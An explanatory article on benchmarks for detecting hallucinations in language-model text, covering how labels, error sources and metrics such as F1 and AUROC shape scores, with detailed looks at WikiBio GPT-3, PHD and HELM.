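# Benchmarks for Detecting Hallucinations in Sentences and Passages Written by Language Models

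## What hallucination detection benchmarks measure

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, sometimes write fluent text that is false or that departs from a document they were supposed to follow. Researchers call such content a hallucination. A detector is any method that decides whether a model's output contains a hallucination, or estimates how probable that is. A hallucination detection benchmark tests detectors on model outputs in which someone has already marked the false or unsupported parts. Researchers compare each detector's results with those marks.

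A hallucination detection benchmark tests the detector, and the model that wrote the texts only supplies material. Other benchmarks, such as *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) and *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026), measure how often models hallucinate by putting questions to a range of models and counting the hallucinated answers or claims. Counting at that scale also requires a detector. *HalluHard* used a language model with web search to check each claim, then compared its judgments with those of human annotators on about 120 claims. The model agreed with the annotators 87.9% of the time about whether the cited source supported the claim, while the two annotators agreed with each other 92.5% of the time. A detection benchmark also checks a detector's accuracy, but it uses more texts and can test any detector.

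Belikova and Rykov (2026) argue in *Mycelium*, a study of how these benchmarks differ, that a reported score depends on both the detector and the benchmark. Benchmarks differ in what they count as an error, how much text each label covers, how the errors arose, and how the score is calculated. Any of these differences can change the score even when the detector stays the same.

### Factuality and faithfulness

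Factuality is agreement with what is true in the world, while faithfulness is support from the document or other input that the model received. A statement with one of these properties usually has the other, though it can have only one.

*A Survey of Automatic Hallucination Evaluation on Natural Language Generation* (Qi, Gui and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which faithfulness to a source conflicts with factual accuracy. A news passage about Taylor Swift wrongly gives the title of her album *1989 (Taylor's Version)* as *1988 (Taylor's Version)*. If a model summarised the passage, a sentence saying that *1989* topped vinyl sales would be true but unsupported, because the source contains no such title. A sentence saying that *1988* topped vinyl sales would be supported but false. A perfect detector of unfaithful content would flag only the first sentence, and a perfect detector of factual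 errors would flag only the second.

Benchmarks in which the model works from a document mostly label faithfulness. When the model writes from memory, annotators have no document to compare with, so they look up the facts and label factuality. Many papers also call unfaithful content "intrinsic" when it contradicts the source and "extrinsic" when the source neither supports nor contradicts it. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) uses the terms this way and counts both kinds as hallucinations.

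Bang and colleagues define hallucination differently, as output inconsistent with the model's input or its training data. Under this definition, a model that repeats a falsehood it learned in training makes a factual error but does not hallucinate. The definition has some appeal for studying why a model went wrong, but it is hard to apply to a finished text because annotators can rarely inspect the training data. Detection benchmarks that label factuality count the repeated falsehood as an error regardless of its origin.

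### Sentences, passages and the step between them

A sentence-level benchmark labels each sentence separately, while a passage-level benchmark gives one label to the whole output, which many papers call the response. Some benchmarks label units smaller than a sentence, such as spans or atomic claims. A span is the exact stretch of words that an annotator marks as wrong. An atomic claim is a single checkable statement extracted from the text, usually by a language model.

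Sentences are easy to separate, but a single sentence can mix true and false claims. "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw and won three Nobel Prizes" is right about her birthplace but wrong about the prizes, since she won two. To allow for such cases, *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) labels each sentence as accurate, minor inaccurate (on topic but containing some false information) or major inaccurate (entirely hallucinated). Most benchmarks use only two labels, so the Curie sentence would count as an error.

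Sentence labels can produce a passage label, while a passage label cannot show which sentence was at fault. There are two common ways to make the step up:

- Under the any-error rule, one bad sentence condemns the passage. Chen and colleagues give each answer the strictest label that any of its sentences received, and they describe this as standard practice in work on faithfulness.
- Under averaging, the passage gets the mean of its sentence labels. Manakul and colleagues score accurate sentences 0, minor inaccurate ones 0.5 and major inaccurate ones 1. The passage score is then a matter of degree, and they test whether a detector's scores rise and fall with it.

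Passage-level results depend on whether a benchmark labels a passage as hallucinated when any sentence contains an error, or averages the scores of its sentences. If each sentence in a ten-sentence passage has an independent 10% chance of containing an error, the chance that none contains an error is $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%, so the any-error rule labels about 65% of such passages as hallucinated. Averaging gives the same passages a mean score of 0.1. With twenty sentences, the any-error figure rises to 88%, while the average stays at 0.1. A high share of hallucinated passages can therefore mean that a model is unreliable, or only that it writes long passages.

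Real errors tend to cluster, which lowers the share of passages with at least one error. Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher (2025), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions*, labelled 400 conversations, each with two questions and two answers. They found hallucinations in 31.4% of the answers and 40.8% of the conversations. If errors were independent, at least 53% of the conversations would contain one. The calculation for ten sentences therefore shows the direction of the effect but probably overstates its size.

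A detector's false alarm rate can also be much higher on passages than on sentences. Suppose a detector judges sentences one at a time and wrongly flags 5% of the correct ones. If those false alarms are independent, it will flag at least one sentence in about 40% of error-free ten-sentence passages, and all of those passages will be misclassified under the any-error rule.

### Where the errors come from

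Testing a detector requires texts that contain errors, and there are three ways to get such texts. A natural error is one that a model makes while trying to do an ordinary task. An elicited error is also a genuine model mistake, but it occurs under conditions chosen to make mistakes likely, such as withholding the document that a question depends on. An induced error is one that the benchmark's builders create by asking a model to write something false or by editing a falsehood into a text.

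Papers use different terms for these. Belikova and Rykov call them "natural", "semi-natural" and "synthetic". Chen and colleagues distinguish only between "organic" errors, which come from a model's unaltered responses, and non-organic ones. Ren and colleagues focus on who wrote the prompts. They reserve "authentic" for exchanges with real users, and use "simulated interactive generation" when researchers take existing questions or write their own, collect ordinary model answers and look for mistakes in them. The table shows roughly how the terms correspond.

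| Kind of error | Belikova and Rykov | Chen and colleagues | Ren and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural, real users' prompts | natural | organic | authentic |
| Natural, researchers' prompts | natural | organic | simulated interactive |
| Elicited | semi-natural | organic, if nobody altered the response | no separate term |
| Induced | synthetic | non-organic | deliberately induced |

Chen and colleagues built their own benchmark from questions on which one model's answer shared few words with the reference answer, because they expected more hallucinations there. The errors are "organic" in their sense because nobody tampered with the answers, but the selection raised the share of errors above what it would have been without filtering.

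Induced errors are popular because they take little work to label. If a model has followed an instruction to write a false answer, the answer can be labeled false without an annotator looking for the mistake. Builders can also choose how many errors of each kind to include. However, the errors reflect the instruction, and Chen and colleagues found them easier to detect than natural ones. Natural errors are closer to those a detector has to catch in use, but their number and kind depend on the model and the task, and someone has to find them.

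### The main families of detectors

Most detectors belong to one of five families:

- An LLM judge is a language model that someone prompts to read the output, along with any source document, and say whether it contains a hallucination.
- Sample comparison puts the same prompt to the model several times and treats disagreement among the responses as a sign of error.
- Evidence checking compares the output, often claim by claim, with a supplied document or with material from a search.
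- A trained classifier is a model that researchers have fitted to labelled examples of correct and hallucinated text.
- A probe is a small classifier that takes as input the internal activations of a language model, the numbers it computes on the way to its output.

Sample comparison looks for disagreement among a model's responses to the same prompt. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model asked to name the target of the cancer drug sotorasib. The model sometimes answers KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes KRAS G12D, which is not. The paper's method groups the sampled answers by meaning and measures how widely they spread over the groups. SelfCheckGPT (Manakul and colleagues) instead compares each sentence of a passage with other passages that the model wrote from the same prompt.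 Neither method needs a reference text. However, a model that gives the same wrong answer every time shows no disagreement, and Farquhar and colleagues say their method does not suit such errors.

Detectors also differ in the access they need. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) sorts them into black-box methods, which use only text; grey-box methods, which use the probabilities a model assigned to its own words; and white-box methods, which use the model's internal states. The access available limits which detectors a benchmark can test. If the benchmark's texts came from a commercial model whose internal states are not public, nobody outside the company can run white-box methods on that model. Researchers can run the texts through an open model and use its internal states instead, but these are a different signal.

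### How far annotators agree

Many of these benchmarks use labels from human annotators, who sometimes disagree. The share of items on which two annotators give the same label is a poor measure of their agreement, particularly when errors are rare, because chance alone can make it high. Two annotators who each mark 10% of sentences as false at random will agree on about 82% of them.

Chance-corrected measures subtract the agreement that luck would produce. The usual one is kappa:

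$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance, which is what the two random annotators would get. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* (Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix, 2025) gives the example of two obstetricians who agree on 85% of fetal heart traces. Given how often each of them calls a trace abnormal, they would agree on 52% by chance, so kappa is about 0.69. This is Cohen's kappa, which is for two annotators. Fleiss's kappa handles more than two, and Krippendorff's alpha is similar but corrects for chance slightly differently.

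Agreement scores for hallucination labels are normally well below 1. Ren and colleagues' three annotators reached a Fleiss's kappa of 0.591, which is conventionally considered moderate. When a detector's output differs from the label on such a benchmark, the label is sometimes wrong.

### Scoring a detector

Suppose a detector gives a yes-or-no verdict on every item. Write $tp$ for the number of real errors it flags, $fp$ for the correct items it flags by mistake and $fn$ for the real errors it misses. Precision is the share of flagged items that are real errors, $tp/(tp+fp)$. Recall is the share of real errors that the detector flags, $tp/(tp+fn)$. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, which Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, also write in terms of counts:

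$$F_1 = \frac{2\,tp}{2\,tp + fp + fn}$$

This formula leaves out correct items that the detector does not flag. Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, includes them, as does balanced accuracy, which averages the share of errors flagged and the share of correct items not flagged.

Many detectors output a score, so someone has to choose the threshold above which an item is flagged. Two measures avoid this choice by covering every threshold. AUROC is the area under a curve that plots recall against the share of correct items that are flagged. It equals the probability that the detector ranks a random hallucinated item above a random correct one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The other measure, the area under the precision-recall curve, has no fixed chance level. A random detector scores the base rate, which is the share of items that belong to the class being detected (Saito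 and Rehmsmeier, 2015, *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*). In the data of Manakul and colleagues, 73% of sentences contain an error, so a random detector scores about 73 out of 100 at finding the false sentences and 27 at finding the true ones.

F1 depends on the base rate as well, and there the dependence is easier to miss. Consider a detector that flags everything. It catches every error, so its recall is 1. Its precision is the base rate $p$, since that is the share of flagged items that are real errors. Hence:

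$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot p \cdot 1}{p + 1} = \frac{2p}{1+p}$$

A detector that flags every item has an F1 score of 0.18 when the base rate of hallucination is 10%, 0.67 when it is 50%, and 0.84 when it is 73%. Lipton and colleagues proved that a detector that cannot tell items apart maximizes its expected F1 by flagging all of them. If it flags a random share $q$ of the items and the base rate is $p$, its expected F1 is $2pq/(p+q)$, which rises with $q$.

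The share of positive items also affects the F1 of detectors with some skill. Saito and Rehmsmeier take a classifier that catches 60% of positives and wrongly flags 40% of negatives. Its F1 is 0.60 on 20 items when 10 are positive, but 0.43 when only 5 are, even though those two rates are unchanged. Flagging every item would score 0.67 on the first set, beating the classifier, but 0.40 on the second, where the classifier does better.

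Results from Chen and colleagues show this effect in actual comparisons. They ran a version of SelfCheckGPT using OpenAI's GPT-4-mini on four sets of answers to questions with accompanying source text: the question-answering part of HaluEval, whose errors are induced; the question-answering part of RAGTruth; a set of 100 answers called Dolly; and their own benchmark, TRIVIA+. The base rates in the table are calculated from the precision, recall and accuracy they report on the test items.

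| Benchmark | Base rate in test items | F1 of flagging everything | F1 of SelfCheckGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | 50% | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| Dolly | 45% | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| TRIVIA+ | 35% | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| RAGTruth | 18% | 0.31 | 0.34 |

SelfCheckGPT's F1 is about twice as high on Dolly as on RAGTruth, but on both it is barely more useful than flagging everything. The base rate has to come from the items actually scored. In the RAGTruth row, for example, it is 18% for the test items, well below the 29.1% that Chen and colleagues list for the question-answering part as a whole.

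The threshold is part of the problem there. Chen and colleagues set it at the value that gave SelfCheckGPT its highest F1, and a weak detector gets its highest F1 by flagging nearly everything. At that threshold, SelfCheckGPT had a recall of 0.94 and a precision of 0.21 on RAGTruth, which means it flagged about 80% of the answers.

Printing the flag-everything score next to each F1 is easy and would prevent the worst misreadings. F1 would still not be comparable across benchmarks, because the margin over that baseline also changes with the base rate, as the 20-item example shows. *Master your Metrics with Calibration* (2019) proposes recomputing precision-based scores so that they no longer depend on the base rate. AUROC, which Li and colleagues adopt as their main measure, needs no such adjustment because it uses only the share of hallucinated items flagged and the share of correct items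 flagged. However, it requires a detector that ranks items, and an LLM judge that answers only yes or no does not rank them.

AUROC is still a poor guide to what a user will experience. The classifier in the 20-item example has the same recall and false-alarm rate on both sets, but 60% of its flags are correct on one and 33% on the other, a difference that someone reading the flagged sentences will notice. AUROC also corrects only for how common errors are in a benchmark. If the errors in one benchmark are more obvious than those in another, every detector will score higher on it, whichever metric is used.

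## Generated biographies labelled by sentence (WikiBio GPT-3)

WikiBio GPT-3 is a set of 238 short biographies written by OpenAI's GPT-3, with a human label on every sentence. Manakul and colleagues built it in 2023 to test SelfCheckGPT, because they knew of no standard dataset for the purpose. Its errors are ones GPT-3 made while writing the biographies. The builders of an earlier dataset had created errors by altering true text, and such errors might not resemble the ones models make on their own.

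The subjects came from WikiBio, an older dataset of opening paragraphs from Wikipedia biographies. Manakul and colleagues ranked its test articles by paragraph length and drew 238 at random from the longest fifth, to avoid very obscure people. They gave text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3, the prompt "This is a Wikipedia passage about {concept}:", replacing {concept} with the person's name. The passages it generated average eight sentences.

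Annotators labelled all 1,908 sentences:

| Label | Score | Sentences | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major inaccurate | 1 | 761 | 39.9% |
| Minor inaccurate | 0.5 | 631 | 33.1% |
| Accurate | 0 | 516 | 27.0% |

A passage's score is the mean of its sentence scores.

Only 201 sentences had two annotators, and the harsher label was used when they disagreed. Cohen's kappa was 0.748 on whether a sentence contained any error but 0.595 on the choice among all three labels, so annotators agreed less on how bad an error was. The guideline's wording may be part of the reason. It defines a major inaccurate sentence as entirely hallucinated and then explains this as "unrelated to the topic", but an entirely hallucinated sentence can still be about the right person.

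### What one label per sentence loses

Suppose that Ada Thornley, an invented Scottish chemist, was born in Leith in 1902, studied at Edinburgh and taught at Leeds. She married an engineer in 1930, had two daughters and died in York. A model writes this biography of her:

| Sentence | Facts right | Facts wrong | Label | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada Thornley was a Scottish chemist. | 2 | 0 | Accurate | 0 |
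| Born in Leith in 1912, she studied at Edinburgh and taught at Leeds. | 3 | 1 | Minor inaccurate | 0.5 |
| She married a painter in 1940, had three sons and died in York. | 1 | 4 | Minor inaccurate | 0.5 |
| She played hockey for Scotland and sailed alone to Iceland. | 0 | 2 | Major inaccurate | 1 |

The passage score is $(0 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 1)/4 = 0.5$.

The second sentence has three correct facts and one wrong date, while almost everything in the third is wrong, yet both get the same label. The main sentence-level test is even coarser because it merges minor and major inaccurate into a single "non-factual" class. The error in Thornley's birth year then counts as much as the error about her hockey career. A detector that flags the second sentence also gets full credit even if it scored Leeds as doubtful and 1912 as correct. Someone who deletes the flagged sentence loses three true facts along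 with the false one.

Manakul and colleagues acknowledge that a sentence can mix true and false information, and such sentences are easy to find in their data. *FactSelfCheck* (Sawczyn, Binkowski and colleagues, 2025) extracted an average of 3.24 facts per sentence from these biographies and scored each fact separately. One passage opens by correctly calling Kenan Hasagić a Bosnian professional footballer, but gets his birth date wrong and calls him a midfielder when he was a goalkeeper. SelfCheckGPT gave the whole sentence 1.0, its worst possible score. FactSelfCheck gave 1.00 to the birth date, 0.20 to the occupation and 0.00 to the nationality.

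Flagging suspect facts seems to help a model correct its text more than flagging suspect sentences. Sawczyn and colleagues asked GPT-4o to correct the biographies, then used a second GPT-4o prompt to check the results against Wikipedia. With no hints, 23% of the corrected sentences were factual. A list of suspect sentences raised this to 25%, and a list of suspect facts raised it to 31%. The two lists came from different detectors, so some of the gap may reflect the quality of the detectors rather than the difference between facts and sentences.

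Marín (2026), in *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs*, makes a related criticism that the dataset pools wholesale inventions with small substitutions, such as a wrong name in an otherwise normal sentence. Marín's detector compares the positions of texts in an embedding space, where texts with similar wording and subject lie close together, so it should detect inventions but miss substitutions. On 102 sentences from the dataset, it did worse than an off-the-shelf classifier, which Marín attributes to this mixture. Marín incorrectly says that annotators marked any incorrect detail as major inaccurate, when the guideline makes most such sentences minor inaccurate. The criticism still applies to any test that merges the two labels.

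### How SelfCheckGPT scores a sentence

SelfCheckGPT is a form of sample comparison, and it works as follows:

1. The model that wrote the passage writes 20 more from the same prompt. The original used temperature 0, which keeps the model to its most probable wording, and the new samples use temperature 1, which lets them vary.
2. A comparison method checks each sentence of the original against each sample.
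3. The average over the samples is the sentence's inconsistency score. A high score suggests a hallucination.
4. The average over the sentences is the passage's score.

Manakul and colleagues tried five comparison methods. The most accurate was to prompt a language model, in the main results OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo, with one sample and one sentence and ask whether the sample supports the sentence. "Yes" counts as 0, "no" as 1 and anything else as 0.5. With $x_i^n$ for the result of checking sentence $i$ against sample $n$, and $N$ samples, the score is:

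$$S(i) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} x_i^n$$

If 14 of 20 samples fail to support the sentence about Thornley's birth and career and the other six support it, the sentence scores 0.7. This score does not show that the date was the problem.

The other four methods need less computation. One uses a small classifier trained on natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one text follows from or contradicts another, and averages the probability that the samples contradict the sentence. Another uses BERTScore to measure how similar in meaning the sentence is to the closest sentence in each sample. A third generates multiple-choice questions about the sentence and checks whether the samples lead to the same answers. The simplest, called unigram, finds the word in the sentence that is rarest across the samples.

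Prompting takes 38,160 questions for the whole dataset, which cost about $20 with gpt-3.5-turbo in 2023. Using four samples instead of 20 avoids most of this cost, and it lowered the correlation with the annotators' passage scores only from 0.78 to 0.76.

### Results against a 73% baseline

The first three results columns below show the area under the precision-recall curve, multiplied by 100. The last shows the Pearson correlation between a detector's passage scores and the annotators' scores, where 1 is perfect and 0 means no linear relationship.

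| Detector | Non-factual sentences | Major errors, excluding wholly false passages | Accurate sentences | Passage correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 73.0 | 29.7 | 27.0 | none given |
| GPT-3's own word probabilities (average) | 83.2 | 38.9 | 54.0 | 0.57 |
| SelfCheckGPT, BERTScore | 82.0 | 46.0 | 44.2 | 0.58 |
| SelfCheckGPT, questions | 84.3 | 40.1 | 48.1 | 0.61 |
| SelfCheckGPT, unigram | 85.6 | 41.0 | 58.5 | 0.65 |
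| SelfCheckGPT, NLI | 92.5 | 45.2 | 66.1 | 0.74 |
| SelfCheckGPT, prompt | 93.4 | 53.2 | 67.1 | 0.78 |
| Prompt, with the Wikipedia paragraph in place of samples | 93.6 | 65.3 | 73.1 | 0.86 |

SelfCheckGPT with prompting scores 93.4 at finding inaccurate sentences. Most of the sentences are inaccurate, so random guessing already scores about 73, and the detector gains about 20 of the remaining 27 points. When the task is to find the accurate sentences, the random baseline drops to 27.0 and the detector scores 67.1 on the same texts, with the same judgments.

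The high base rate can also inflate the results of detectors that give many sentences the same score. Sawczyn and colleagues warn that even a detector that gives every sentence the same score can get a high area under this curve. This happens when software starts the curve at a precision of 1 and draws a straight line to the first real point. On this dataset, such a detector would get an area of $(1 + 0.73)/2$, or about 86.5 on the table's scale, which is higher than the results for three of the five versions of SelfCheckGPT.

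The bottom row of the table is probably the best reason to distrust the first column, which is the one most later papers report. In that row, the real Wikipedia paragraph replaces the samples, which should help a detector a great deal. It does help on every other measure, but it adds only 0.2 points on non-factual sentences, so the first column hardly distinguishes a detector that has the reference text from one that does not.

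### Wholly false passages and errors that cascade

Some of the biographies are fabricated from beginning to end. Manakul and colleagues call these total hallucinations, and their counts for the remaining passages imply that there are 32, containing 276 sentences. These biographies make up 13% of the passages but contain 36% of all the major inaccurate sentences. A detector can label all of those sentences correctly just by identifying the people about whom GPT-3 had no information.

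The second column of results excludes these passages and measures the detection of major inaccurate sentences only. SelfCheckGPT with prompting scores 53.2 there, against 29.7 for random scores. The task is difficult partly because flagging a minor inaccurate sentence now counts as an error, so the detector has to separate major from minor inaccuracies, the distinction on which the annotators agreed least.

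Errors also build on one another within a passage. In the first sentence, Hasagić plays for Željezničar. In the second, he starts his career there in 2006, and in the third, he has made more than 200 appearances and won two trophies for the club. According to Wikipedia, he began at FK Rudar, joined Željezničar in 2003 and left for Turkey in the 2004–05 season. The passage also dates his first match for Bosnia to 2011, but he played it in February 2003. The later date fits better with the false birth date of April 1988, which would have made him 14 at the time of the real match.

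*How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) studied this behaviour in question answering. ChatGPT and GPT-4 often gave a wrong answer and then justified it with a false claim, yet they could identify 67% and 87% of their own mistakes, respectively. An early error led the models to make others that they would otherwise have avoided. The same may happen in biographies, although the experiments did not include any.

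Detectors that rely on word probabilities can miss cascading errors, because a false statement can be quite probable once the text contains an earlier falsehood. *HalluEntity* (2025) gives the example of a passage about the footballer Fernandinho, in which a probability-based detector assigned more uncertainty to "Fernandinho began" than to the false "Shakhtar Donetsk in 2005" later on. The detector Focus, which carries uncertainty forward from earlier words, missed fewer of these late errors. SelfCheckGPT should be less vulnerable, since its new samples start from the prompt and need not repeat the original mistake.

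The labels do not distinguish an original error from later errors that follow from it. If one mistake leads to five false sentences, a detector can get credit five times for catching it. The dataset therefore has fewer independent examples than its 1,908 sentences suggest, and differences of about a point between detectors probably mean little.

### One genre and one old model

Nearly all the passages are about individual people, and Manakul and colleagues suggest extending the work to places and objects. Biographies contain many names and dates, which are easy to compare across samples, but little reasoning or advice. A later benchmark, PHD, also uses encyclopedia-style passages but labels each one as a whole.

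All the text comes from text-davinci-003, which OpenAI has since withdrawn. Detectors that need a model's word probabilities or internal states must now get them by running the text through a substitute model, which can work badly. When Manakul and colleagues used the average word probabilities of OPT-30B, an open model from Meta, the score for non-factual sentences was 67.7, below the random baseline. The passage scores had a correlation of −0.32 with the annotators', so the substitute tended to rank the worse passages as better. A weak result for such a detector on this dataset may therefore be due more to the substitute than to the method.

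### Detectors of 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use the dataset regularly, and the prompt version of SelfCheckGPT remains hard to beat on it. Sawczyn and colleagues reran that version with Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, and got 93.6. Their own detector, which also scores every fact, reached 92.5.

Gupta, Panicker and colleagues (2025) designed ConFactCheck, the detector in *Consistency Is the Key*, to make fewer calls to a model. It picks out key facts such as names and dates, turns each into a question, and checks whether a model's answer matches the text. With Llama 3.1 8B, it scored 86 and SelfCheckGPT with prompting scored 92.

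Small models can do much worse. *SelfCheck-Eval* (2025) prompted several without worked examples. Microsoft's Phi-3 scored 89.3, but Google's Gemma 7B scored 75.4, and its passage ranking barely correlated with the annotators' (0.05). *KEA Explain* (2025), which looks up the text's claims in the database Wikidata, reports an area of 0.77. The paper suggests that its queries fail to retrieve some niche entities, so the detector may flag true statements.

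*Low-Cost Black-Box Detection of LLM Hallucinations via Dynamical System Prediction* (Wilson and Akrout, 2026) presents a detector that needs neither extra samples nor outside evidence. It converts a text into a sequence of embeddings, one per token (a word or part of a word). Two models, one fitted to accurate text and the other to hallucinated text, then predict each embedding from the one before, and the detector classifies the text by which model predicts it better. It scored between 82.2 and 85.3 across five embedding models.

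| Detector | Score on non-factual sentences | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| SelfCheckGPT, prompt, Llama 3.1 70B | 93.6 | Sawczyn and colleagues |
| FactSelfCheck, Llama 3.1 70B | 92.5 | Sawczyn and colleagues |
| SelfCheckGPT, prompt, Llama 3.1 8B | 92 | Gupta and colleagues |
| Prompted Phi-3 | 89.3 | *SelfCheck-Eval* |
| ConFactCheck, Llama 3.1 8B | 86 | Gupta and colleagues |
| Embedding prediction, best version | 85.3 | Wilson and Akrout |
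| Wikidata comparison | 77 | *KEA Explain* |
| Prompted Gemma 7B | 75.4 | *SelfCheck-Eval* |
| Random | 73.0 | Manakul and colleagues |

Wilson and Akrout describe their results as better than SelfCheckGPT's, but they compare them with the BERTScore version, which scored 81.96. The prompt version had scored 93.42 three years earlier. Their method may still be useful because it takes so little computation. However, it needs labelled examples, and they used 206 of the 238 passages for fitting, which left 32 for the test.

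The dataset has no training portion, so anyone tuning a detector on it must either set passages aside or tune on the test data. Sawczyn and colleagues refused to compare their detector with another whose developers had tuned six settings on the test data. In their own correction experiment, however, they chose the thresholds that gave the highest F1 on the same biographies.

They also built a second dataset, FavaMultiSamples, from 460 answers by GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to a wider range of questions. Only 21.7% of its sentences contain an error, and SelfCheckGPT with prompting scores 46.9 at finding them, about half its score on the biographies. The lower error rate explains much of the drop, but probably not all of it, because SelfCheckGPT scores 74.3 at finding accurate sentences in the biographies, which are about as rare (27%) as false sentences are in FavaMultiSamples.

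## Encyclopedia-style passages labelled as a whole (PHD and HELM)

Someone deciding whether to show or discard an answer needs a judgment on the whole text, and may not care which sentence is wrong. *A New Benchmark and Reverse Validation Method for Passage-level Hallucination Detection* (Yang, Sun and Wan, 2023) introduced PHD for this use. It contains 300 short encyclopedia entries that ChatGPT wrote, each with one label. HELM, which followed in 2024, contains text from six open models, with labels for both sentences and passages.

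### PHD: subjects ChatGPT knows little about

ChatGPT made few mistakes on common subjects, so Yang and colleagues looked for subjects it was likely to know less well. They took entities, meaning the subjects of Wikipedia articles, from an August 2021 copy of Wikipedia. They used the number of Google results for each entity as a rough estimate of how much text about it ChatGPT had seen in training. They then drew 100 entities at random from each of three ranges of result counts and gave ChatGPT the prompt "Please write a brief Wikipedia for {Entity}". ChatGPT produced the errors itself, but how common they are depends largely on the ranges chosen.

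Ten people took a qualifying test for the annotation work, and three passed. These three compared each entry with the Wikipedia article, then searched the web for claims that the article did not settle. They labelled a whole passage non-factual if it contained a single false or unverifiable claim, even a minor one. Agreement was high for hallucination labels. Fleiss's kappa among the annotators was 0.77, and their average Cohen's kappa with the researchers was 0.848 on examples that the researchers had labelled themselves.

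The annotators judged 78 of the 300 passages (26%) non-factual. The rate was 40% in the band with the fewest Google results, 24% in the middle band and 14% in the top band, so the band alone helps predict the label. Flagging every passage in the lower two bands, without reading any of them, catches 64 of the 78 non-factual passages and has an F1 of 0.46, compared with 0.41 for flagging all 300.

### Reverse validation

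Yang and colleagues also proposed a detector, reverse validation, which tests whether a passage leads back to its subject:

1. A language model removes the entity's name from the passage and turns the rest into a query. In one version, the query is a question that the entity should answer. In the other, it is a list of requirements that the entity should meet.
2. The model answers the query. In the requirements version, it also states what percentage of the requirements its answer meets.
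3. Software compares the answer with the original name, letter by letter. If they differ, the detector flags the passage. The requirements version also flags it unless the stated percentage is above 90.

False details make poor search terms, so a passage full of them should lead to the wrong entity or to none. The method needs neither outside evidence nor access to the model's probabilities.

The requirements version did best on PHD, with an F1 of 0.59, and the question version scored 0.52. SelfCheckGPT with BERTScore scored 0.41 because it flagged nearly every passage. Yang and colleagues had tuned its threshold on WikiBio GPT-3, where almost every passage contains an error. LMvsLM, in which one model cross-examines another, scored 0.26. ChatGPT labelled all 300 passages factual when simply asked whether each one was.

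The table shows the requirements version's results by band. The last column is calculated from the reported precision and recall.

| Google results | Base rate | F1 of flagging everything | F1 of reverse validation | Bad passages flagged | Correct passages flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100,000 | 40% | 0.57 | 0.64 | 85% | 55% |
| 100,000 to 1 million | 24% | 0.39 | 0.64 | 71% | 16% |
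| Over 1 million | 14% | 0.25 | 0.42 | 64% | 23% |
| All | 26% | 0.41 | 0.59 | 77% | 29% |

Yang and colleagues note the low F1 in the top band and suggest that detection may be harder for well-known entities. Much of that drop comes from the lower base rate. Judged by the last two columns, the detector separates correct passages from incorrect ones least well in the bottom band, where it flags more than half of the correct passages. This is probably because ChatGPT often cannot name an obscure entity even from an accurate description, so the detector partly measures obscurity. Exact string matching causes other false alarms. For example, when the entity was "Maximilian II Emanuel", the model answered "Max Emanuel, Elector of Bavaria", which counted as a mismatch.

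On WikiBio GPT-3, the question version flagged 74.2% of passages, the requirements version 67.2% and LMvsLM 29.8%. Yang and colleagues tested only 200 passages, all of which contained errors, so these figures measure recall, although the paper calls them accuracy. A detector that flagged every passage would have scored 100%.

### Errors from outdated knowledge

Reverse validation missed some errors that had once been true. According to one passage, the National Hockey League had 31 teams, but another joined in 2021. According to a second, the band Lacrimosa had 13 studio albums, which left out one released that year. Yang and colleagues conclude that no detector relying only on the model's own knowledge can catch such errors, because the model repeats them consistently.

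The argument is sound, but the hockey example is weaker evidence for it than it looks. A question about the professional ice hockey league of North America would probably still produce the right name if the passage had said the league had 25 teams. Reverse validation can miss any small error in a passage that otherwise identifies its subject, whether or not the model's knowledge is out of date.

### HELM: continuations from six open models

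Su, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unsupervised Real-Time Hallucination Detection based on the Internal States*, built HELM so that researchers could test detectors on the internal states of the models that wrote the text. WikiBio GPT-3 and PHD do not allow this because their texts come from closed models. Stanford University's better-known HELM, a general test of language models, is unrelated.

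The six models are Falcon-40B, GPT-J-6B, OPT-6.7B and three versions of Meta's Llama 2 (7B base, 7B chat and 13B chat). Each received the title and first sentence of a Wikipedia article and continued the text. According to the dataset's documentation in Ecosyste.ms' *MIND* (2024), the models generated the most probable token at each step, up to a maximum of 128 tokens. The passages average just under three sentences.

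Two annotators checked each sentence against Wikipedia, then against Google results if Wikipedia was inconclusive. Su and colleagues kept only the labels both annotators agreed on. This makes the remaining labels more reliable but probably removes many of the hardest cases. The passage labels follow the any-error rule.

Su and colleagues report 3,342 labelled sentences in 1,224 passages, but the total in their table is 3,582 sentences, and the table's six rows add up to 3,437.

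For each sentence and passage, HELM stores token probabilities and summaries of the model's internal activations, such as the last token's hidden states averaged over all layers. A researcher can test a probe on these without running the model. The six models are public, so anyone can run them again if a probe needs something that HELM does not store.

### MIND's results

Su and colleagues' own detector, MIND, is a probe trained without human labels. They cut a Wikipedia article off just before a randomly chosen name and let the model continue. The continuation counts as correct if it starts with the right name and as a hallucination if the name does not appear at all. They then train a small neural network to distinguish the two using the model's internal state at the last token.

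These automatic labels are sometimes wrong. *Unsupervised Hallucination Detection by Inspecting Reasoning Processes* (Srey, Wu and Luu, 2025) gives the example of a continuation that correctly calls Marie Curie the first woman to win a Davy Medal, but is labelled a hallucination because the original article mentioned something else at that point.

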